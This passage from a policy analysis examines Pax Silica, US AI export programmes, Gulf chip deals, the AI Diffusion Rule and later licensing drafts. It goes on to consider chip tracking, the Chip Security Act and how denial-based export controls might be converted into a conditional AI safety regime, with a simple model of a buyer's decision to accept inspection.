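This is the closest Pax Silica has come to a control list, but the categories are too broad for a customs officer to decide whether a particular etching machine needs a licence. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, notes that the signatories have no common list and no legally binding limits on exports to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) likewise finds no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Any effect on sales will depend on what each government does next.

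Open Magazine, citing the Financial Times, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the following week. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese official newspaper, still counted only nine partners besides the United States on 25 November (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026). 观察者网 reported that some EU governments worried that Washington's wording was too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology rules. Without the Netherlands and Germany, the declaration leaves out the companies that make EUV machines and their mirrors.

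### Money and projects

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. That sum is less than the price of the most expensive EUV machine. The department also hopes to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

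A second project, known as Pax Pass or the Silicon Highway, would speed up shipments of AI goods, beginning in Panama. Approved companies would submit cargo documents for automated risk checks and get faster processing in return. In August the department offered up to $50 million for it and gave applicants eight days to apply, but the public funding notice showed a total budget of zero. Bureaucracy Times cautions that the mismatch does not prove the money was missing.

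The cargo project, Pax Pass, might help a suppliers group more than one would expect from its budget. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the research centre ORF America thinks real-time tracking could help officials enforce export controls on AI chips and critical minerals. But Pax Pass would track goods in transit, and most of the difficulty with AI chips begins after delivery, when a buyer can resell them or rent them out.

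The United Arab Emirates has proposed a platform that comes closer to what Belfield's registry requires. According to Middle East AI News, it would give verifiable information about the location, control and authorised use of advanced American AI chips. The Emirates has a clear motive, because it wants to buy many such chips and must persuade Washington that they will not reach China. A safety regime could use the same platform, but its members would first have to decide which uses to authorise.

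### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the programme on 23 July 2025 in an executive order called "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration runs it. In March 2026 the agency announced that groups of companies led by American industry could submit proposals for 90 days from 1 April, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

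Each consortium offers a full-stack export package, which combines AI hardware, data-centre storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. A health ministry, for example, could buy servers, a language model, protection against hackers and a program for reading medical scans from one consortium instead of four suppliers.

The department accepts two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium covers every layer and keeps a standard package ready for buyers anywhere. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a particular deal and supplies only the layers needed, which gives smaller companies a chance to take part. The commerce secretary chooses the consortia after consulting other departments, including State and Energy. The executive order directs agencies to support chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees and other help, and requires proposals to comply with American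 export controls.

The largest foreign suppliers of the AI stack seem to be excluded from the consortia. The chip-industry association SEMI (2025) asked the Commerce Department to admit vetted foreign companies and to count chipmaking technology as part of the stack. In February 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative to bring partner countries' companies into American packages. But the Atlantic Council notes that the guidance issued in March did not mention the initiative, and that non-American companies appeared to be ineligible.

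Taiwan and South Korea would supply essential parts of most packages built on Nvidia chips, while the American commerce secretary would choose which consortia to back. A suppliers group would give Taiwan and South Korea a say in the terms of sale.

Full-stack exports could still give suppliers more lasting influence than sales of chips alone. A buyer who has only chips can keep running them after a dispute, but one who relies on American models, software updates and security services has more to lose. Suppliers could use that dependence to enforce safety rules. American officials describe a different aim. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, Helberg said that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default", and complained that its opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Buyers of full-stack packages might reasonably worry that the United States would use their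 dependence in the same way.

### The trade agreement with Taiwan

Taiwan has made the United States a firmer commitment on export controls than any Pax Silica text contains. Article 5.2 of their 2026 trade agreement commits Taiwan to match American export rules in return for better access to the American market. The agreement therefore covers the foundry that makes most leading AI processors.

Taiwan has promised to match American controls, which the United States can change for its own reasons and without Taiwan's vote. If Washington adopted a safety condition, the agreement might quickly extend it to Taiwan, but Taiwan could not use the agreement to make Washington adopt or keep one.

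Bean describes Pax Silica and its accompanying bilateral deals as a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, and sees this as a strength because the United States can draw on each partner's advantages. This structure is less suitable for a suppliers group, whose members need to tell one another about sales they have refused. If information passes only between the United States and each partner, Japan may not learn that South Korea has refused a customer.

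### The Gulf chip deals

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two Gulf companies, in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, to buy AI chips with the combined power of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwells, Fudan University reports. If each chip has the total processing performance of Nvidia's B200, about 36,000, the comparison with the older H100 is

35,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 80,000 H100s

That is about the estimated size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

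The Emirates accepted American security and compliance terms, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. American officials thus made access to chips depend on political alignment and investment. Fudan University, writing from a Chinese perspective, sees this as part of a wider pattern, because a withdrawn licensing draft of March 2026 would also have required the largest buyers to invest.

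The deals show that a large buyer will accept intrusive terms to get advanced chips. The Emirates gave up equipment from a major Chinese supplier and later proposed a way to verify where its chips are. It might well have accepted rules on testing dangerous models too, which would probably have been a smaller concession. A buyer with less money or fewer diplomatic ties might have had little to offer, however safely it developed AI.

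### Looking for a safety condition

None of these texts makes access to chips depend on developing AI safely. The Pax Silica Declaration says that "trustworthy systems are essential", but does not say what makes a system trustworthy or what happens to a government that builds untrustworthy ones. Elsewhere it applies "trusted" to partners, developers and networks. The AI Opportunity Statement calls for "secure and trusted AI ecosystems" and does not define those words either.

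The fifth working group under the San Francisco Declaration covers the security and resilience of AI, which the declaration describes as protecting the technology from theft, illicit transfer, disruption or hostile control. A safety condition would also protect people from the technology, for example by requiring developers to test models before release. The cybersecurity layer of a full-stack package has the same limit, since it can keep intruders out of a data centre without restricting what the owner trains there.

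Helberg has come closest to discussing dangerous capabilities. Asked about risks in June, he said his government viewed them "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security" and was carefully managing the release of the most advanced models so that they did not expose partners to attack. That month, according to The National, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a risk that the models could fall into the wrong hands.

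This order shows that the Trump administration will restrict AI because of what a model can do, despite Helberg's preference for opportunity. But officials imposed it unilaterally and defined the excluded users by nationality. It applied to Japanese and British users regardless of their governments' safety rules, and signing the Pax Silica Declaration did not exempt a country's users. If access depended instead on meeting a safety condition, a state could regain it by changing its conduct.

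International safety standards would also face resistance in Washington. New India Abroad reports that a White House adviser "totally" rejected global AI governance. The Atlantic Council still thinks Pax Silica could develop common standards and become a "de facto global AI regulatory zone". The council mainly wants standards that make American products easier to sell in other countries, but officials who wanted safety tests could use the same process to write them.

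### A new name for old policy?

The Elcano Royal Institute describes Pax Silica as a non-binding statement of intent that gave existing chip policies an "epic" frame without adding new ones. The United States already had export-control arrangements with the Netherlands and Japan, minerals agreements with Australia and others, and industrial deals with Taiwan and South Korea. Elcano thinks the new element is political loyalty. In its reading, allies help build the AI supply chain and get priority in a crisis, while "clients" may buy chips and services on Washington's terms.

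Supporters reply that combining these efforts is useful in itself. The Atlantic Council points to the AI Diffusion Rule, which put India, Singapore and the Emirates in a second tier of buyers. These countries resented a policy of keeping them at least a generation behind when the United States also wanted their help with other parts of the supply chain. A single partnership covering minerals, energy and chips could avoid such contradictions. Bean acknowledges that critics find Pax Silica unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but considers it the best available small grouping for maintaining American technological leadership.

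Elcano's description was accurate for the first declaration. Since then, members have added shared definitions, proposed working groups and started a few projects, including a training programme with Stanford University called the Foundry School and plans for an industrial park in the Philippines. These steps go beyond a name but have produced few results. Bean, writing after the June summit, wanted investment announcements, minerals contracts or money from Congress by the first anniversary in December 2026. The San Francisco Declaration instead proposed more meetings.

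The Elcano paper overstates the case when it says that Washington no longer considers it essential to slow its competitors. BIS has kept its restrictions on chipmaking machines, and in November 2026 it issued a rule extending its controls to remote use of AI chips. The rule also added licence requirements for chip shipments to Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica that signed the San Francisco Declaration the same month. The single partnership has not removed the contradictions that the Atlantic Council hoped it would.

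Objections from Europe and China are more about power than duplication. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France, the most vocal European sceptic, presented the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe. Science and Technology Daily calls the San Francisco signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. At the launch, the State Department had said that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", as LatestLY reported.

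The declarations do not prohibit any sales, so they give little support to the Chinese charge of a blockade. The barriers to Chinese buyers come from American, Dutch, Japanese and other national laws, most of which are older than Pax Silica. But the State Department's assurance is also not convincing, because members want to depend less on suppliers outside the group, and China is the main such supplier.

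### Comparison with the Nuclear Suppliers Group

| Feature | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Pax Silica in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Two common lists | None; two broad categories of things to protect |
| Condition for buyers | Safeguards and promises about use | None; a preference for undefined "trusted partners" |
| Notice of refused sales | Members inform one another | No agreed procedure |
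| Legal force | Guidelines that members write into national law | Political declarations |
| Joint projects | Not its main task | Cargo checks, training, a proposed investment fund |
| China | Member | Outside |

By the usual definition, Pax Silica is not a suppliers group, because its members have not agreed on conditions for exporting anything. It does have much of the membership that a suppliers group would need, regular meetings and, according to Verfassungsblog, a secretariat function, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group formally lacks. Its members could ask the fifth working group to draft a control list without founding a new organisation. They would have to decide what to do about members that are large buyers, such as Qatar and the Emirates, which would otherwise help write the rules for their own purchases.

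So far, members have handled their disagreements over restrictions outside Pax Silica. The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, and by November its trade minister was asking Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act if Congress passed it.

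## Turning security export controls into a safety regime

Governments that wanted a safety condition would not have to wait for Pax Silica to adopt one, because they could try to add it to the export controls they already enforce. These controls now serve denial. They keep AI chips and chipmaking machines from particular countries and companies, mostly Chinese, however safely those buyers develop AI. To convert them, governments would have to change five elements:

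1. The legal purpose, from holding back a rival to preventing dangerous AI development anywhere.
2. The control list, so that it covers what an unsafe developer would need in any country.
3. The test for buyers, from nationality to conduct.
4. The evidence, from where chips are to how their owners use them.
5. The promise, from a licence that officials may grant to supply that a compliant buyer can count on.

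### Legal purpose

American law gives officials broad discretion over export controls. BIS can put a company on its Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, and it could argue that reckless AI development harms those interests. The stated aim of the controls would be harder to change. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and that "no way are we going to let them catch up". Under a safety regime, suppliers would have to sell chips to China if it developed AI carefully, even if the chips helped it catch up.

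The allies' powers are narrower. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (March 2025) sorts export controls into four kinds and compares American law with that of the main supplier states.

| Kind of control | American example | What allies can do | Use in a safety regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| By item | Licences for AI chips | Add goods to their own lists | Decide which chips and machines need a licence |
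| By buyer | The Entity List | Nothing comparable in EU export law; limited powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Cut off a developer that breaks the rules |
| By use | Any goods for advanced Chinese chip factories | Mainly weapons and military uses | Stop unlisted goods from reaching a prohibited project |
| By service | Americans helping those factories | Weapons-related uses | Stop engineers from helping a prohibited project |

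Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets member states restrict exports of goods outside the common European list to protect human rights or public security, which includes preventing terrorism. The Netherlands cited this article when it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in June 2023. German law also lets the government restrict exports to protect "essential security interests" and prevent disturbances to foreign relations. In Japan, Article 48 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers exports that could obstruct "international peace and security", and the government used it in 2023 to restrict exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

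AI safety would probably be a lawful ground under these statutes if the danger were grave enough. A model that could help terrorists make a pathogen threatens public security in the ordinary sense of the words. The argument is weaker for a model that is merely unreliable or biased. A company could object that a lithography machine is many steps away from any attack, since someone would have to make chips with it, build a data centre, train a model and then misuse it. But the Dutch government has accepted similarly long chains before. CSIS reports that in 2020 the Dutch defence ministry concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons.

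South Korea and Taiwan have less experience with such controls. South Korea has blocked some technology transfers to China, but under a law meant to protect its industrial competitiveness rather than safety. When the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, American officials decided that South Korea had no equivalent controls. Taiwan can restrict particular buyers, and it separately limits the help its citizens and companies may give China's chip industry.

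CSIS concludes that the allies have restricted exports less than the United States partly because they lack legal powers, but also because they lack enforcement staff and, in some cases, the will to act. A safety condition would depend on all three as well. The European Commission, for instance, can make member states require a licence for a listed good, but a national government could then approve every application.

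### The control list and the buyer

A safety regime could begin with the goods that governments already control, but it would have to cover more destinations. German officials told CSIS that their national controls in effect exempt EU members and other allies. This makes sense for a policy aimed at rivals, but an unsafe developer could also be in France or Canada. Export controls also don't cover domestic sales, so the United States would need a separate law for its own developers, as *Chips for Peace* proposes. Because safety depends on the absolute amount of compute rather than a rival's share of it, the control list would need limits that did not rise with each new generation of chips.

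Members would also have to stop companies from moving production to places with weaker rules. After Japan tightened its licensing of chipmaking chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies legally moved some production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule to extend its controls to that production. A group without such a rule would need every country that could host the production to join.

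Dutch and German law may be better suited to setting a safety condition for buyers than to denying them exports. In 2023, a Dutch trade minister described her country's export policy as "country-neutral". Dutch officials consider the product, its use, the end user and the destination case by case, so they could ask every applicant the same questions about AI safety. German officials say they can single out a country only through sanctions, which EU governments must adopt unanimously.

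A general question about safety would leave too much to each official's judgment, so members would have to publish a standard that a buyer could meet and an exporter could check. It might require developers to report training runs above a certain size, test models for dangerous capabilities, protect weights from theft and admit inspectors. Members would also have to decide what happens if one company breaks the rules in a state that otherwise enforces them. If they cut off only the company, it might get chips from a neighbour. Cutting off the whole state would give its government a strong reason to act against the offender, but it would also punish developers who had complied.

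### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has twice drafted worldwide chip rules that contained parts of a safety condition. The Biden administration issued the first in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes it as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over other governments. The rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, stayed cut off. Most other countries could import only a limited amount of compute.

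A company in a middle-group country could import the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Data-centre companies could exceed these caps if they met strict security standards and reported regularly to American officials. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. Even trusted companies could not build the largest data centres in much of the world, and the rule restricted where developers could store the weights of models trained in such centres.

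The rule was close to a safety condition in some respects, since it covered total compute as well as individual chips, required evidence from data centres, and offered more chips in return for commitments. But its security standards mainly protected chips and weights from theft or diversion, and did not require developers to find out whether their own models were dangerous. A company with 1,700 H100s, training as efficiently as DeepSeek, could also have repeated the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about ten weeks without applying for a licence.

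A country's group also depended on its relations with Washington. Israel, India and Poland were in the middle group, and the rule did not mention any way for them to join the favoured one. The Carnegie Endowment recommended telling governments that they could move up, but not which reforms this would take, so that American negotiators kept their leverage. A safety condition would have to specify its requirements, because buyers can't work towards a standard they haven't been told.

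The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. It failed for reasons that had little to do with safety. American companies wanted access to foreign markets, and partner governments resented being placed in the middle group. In March 2026 a Commerce Department spokesperson still called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal*.

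### The March 2026 licensing draft

The department was by then considering a new rule, with requirements that depended on how many chips a customer wanted. Fudan University infers its likely contents from press reports. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have qualified for simplified treatment. For larger orders, the buyer would have needed the US government's approval before an exporter could apply for a licence, and might have had to disclose its customers and business model and admit American inspectors. If a single company wanted more than 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the company would have had to invest in American AI.

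Because the draft applied worldwide and used the size of the purchase, it came closer than the Diffusion Rule to measuring what a buyer could train. But the top threshold was very high. If a GB300 has at least the total processing performance of a B200, about 36,000, the threshold was equivalent to at least

200,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 456,000 H100s

That is more than five times the estimated size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. A company could have bought enough chips to train a leading model before its government had to promise anything, and the government's promise would have covered security, not safe development.

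The investment requirement cast doubt on the draft's purpose. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said that chip controls could help prevent diversion, but that such broad licence requirements raised concerns that officials wanted leverage over allies more than security. Nvidia and AMD shares fell on 5 March, when Bloomberg reported the draft. A White House official said the draft did not reflect the president's views on exporting American AI, and the administration had withdrawn it by 13 March.

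| Element | AI Diffusion Rule | Draft of March 2026 | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the most powerful AI in the US and allied states | Security and American investment | Prevent dangerous AI development |
| Controlled goods | AI chips and some model weights | AI chips | AI chips, the means to make them, perhaps weights |
| Test for buyers | Country group, then security standards | Size of order; assurances and investment at the top | Published safety standard |
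| Evidence | Company reports and security checks | Disclosure, possibly site visits | Inspections of how buyers use compute |
| Promise | Higher caps after a government agreement | None beyond a possible licence | Supply for buyers who comply |

### Evidence from registries and location checks

Inspectors would need to find the chips before they could examine how the owners use them. A registry, like the one Belfield proposes in his Secure Chips Agreement, records who holds each chip. A location check tests whether the record is true by timing the chip's reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

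Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, combines these delays with data that servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, many of which specialise in renting out AI chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Beijing, but not which building it is in.

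### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a mechanism that detects illegal diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing.

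The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose location signals or settle for "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this wording does not require surprise visits, so owners could prepare for the auditors.

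The objection matters because random checks can be very effective. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and 5 percent are missing. If auditors choose 100 entries from the register at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that they find all of them is

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.6 percent

With a week's notice, the owner could borrow chips from another site and perhaps pass the same audit.

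The House text concerns only diversion. An auditor who confirmed that all 10,000 chips were in the right building would not have to ask whether the owner had used them to train a dangerous model. A safety regime could have the same auditors check how many chips had worked together on one job, and for how long, to set an upper limit on the compute used for training. They would still need the results of tests on the finished model. The bill would help build an inspection system, but Congress or the Commerce Department would have to add safety checks to the inspectors' duties.

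By early December 2026, senior lawmakers had agreed to attach the bill, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

### The promise of supply

An export licence permits a sale but does not oblige anyone to make it. A buyer that accepts inspections therefore needs some assurance that suppliers will not find another reason to refuse. Governments could grant licences for several years at a time, explain refusals to an independent panel, and write into their rules a presumption of approval for buyers that meet the standard. Chipmakers could reserve part of their output for compliant buyers. Every government able to block a sale would have to give this assurance.

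The AI Overwatch Act would make such a promise harder. As Faisal describes it, the act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If it became law in December 2026, an American president could not offer China these chips in return for inspections until mid-2028. After that, Congress could still block individual sales.

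The main objection to converting denial controls is that China, the most important buyer, would not believe the offer. If a state expects suppliers to refuse it chips whatever it does, it sees nothing to gain by complying. If it sees the safety standard as a pretext, it will try to make its own chips. Raimondo's remark gives China grounds for both beliefs. Fudan University's account of the March 2026 draft shows how a Chinese institution may read even a worldwide rule. It says the United States would design the chips, set the rules and "capture the rents".

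Chinese buyers have already responded to expected restrictions by stockpiling. In the summer of 2023, after Japan and the Netherlands had announced equipment controls but before both sets of controls were in force, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking machines in two months, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022.

Defenders of a safety condition reply that it at least offers an excluded state a way back in. A Chinese official who favours stricter AI rules could tell colleagues that the rules would bring in more chips, which the official cannot do under a policy of pure denial. The Emirates' willingness to remove Huawei equipment to get American chips suggests that some governments will change their conduct when they believe the offer.

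### A buyer decides whether to accept inspection

Suppose a state could use 100,000 AI chips a year. It can get the equivalent of 20,000 by making some at home, smuggling others and renting compute abroad. Suppliers offer the full 100,000 if it admits inspectors to its data centres. The state considers inspection as bad as losing 30,000 chips a year, because the inspectors might learn trade secrets or military information.

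Let *p* be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that the suppliers keep their promise. If they break it, the state is left with its 20,000 chips and has already let the inspectors in. Accepting is then worth

100,000*p* + 20,000(1 − *p*) − 30,000 = 80,000*p* − 10,000

Refusing is worth 20,000, so the state accepts only if *p* is above 37.5 percent.

| Situation | Chips without inspection | Cost of inspection, in chips | Trust needed |
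|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20,000 | 30,000 | 37.5% |
| The state thinks the inspectors are spies | 20,000 | 70,000 | 87.5% |
| Its own chip industry has grown | 50,000 | 30,000 | 60% |
| Suppliers already sell most chips without a safety condition | 80,000 | 30,000 | No level is enough |

The objection is right that the state should not admit inspectors if it is sure that suppliers will refuse it chips anyway, since *p* is then zero. Tighter enforcement would not change this, because it makes being refused chips more painful without making compliance more rewarding. The reply is also right that a believable offer can change the state's decision, even if the state does not fully trust the suppliers.

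Suspicion of a pretext is harder to overcome because it both raises the cost of inspection and lowers *p*. Suppliers could reduce the cost by recruiting inspectors from neutral countries and limiting what they may see, and could raise *p* by applying the standard to their own laboratories first.

Years of denying a state chips would make a later conditional offer less attractive, because the longer the state has been building its own industry, the less it needs the offer. Even a state that accepted would probably keep building, as insurance against a broken promise. Sales without a safety condition, such as those of the H200, also weaken the offer, although in China's case Beijing itself has held back many of those chips.

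The two sides could start with a smaller exchange. The state might open one data centre to inspectors, which it considers as bad as losing 3,000 chips, in return for 10,000 more chips. If the suppliers failed to deliver, the state would lose a tenth as much as in the starting case and could send the inspectors home. If the chips arrived, it would have reason to trust the next offer. The suppliers would also benefit, because they could stop after one delivery if the state cheated.

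### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI risks twice in the autumn of 2026. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China that weekend. When Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month, they agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Senate Democrats used the visit to press him on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

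Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 19 November the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition.

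Chip supply remained a separate dispute. BIS had issued its rule on remote access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, so its timing may have had little to do with the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the questions the leaders left open. Analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improved relations.

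No published account of either meeting mentions an offer of chips in return for safety measures. Such an offer may have become less believable to Beijing, because China agreed to an alert system in September and then faced tighter chip controls in November.

The talks could still provide parts of a safety condition. If the two governments agreed on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, a licensing office could ask for the results. Connecting the alert system to chip supply would be riskier, because a government that expected to lose chips after reporting an accident would be tempted to hide it. Suppliers would therefore have to penalise concealment but not honest reports.
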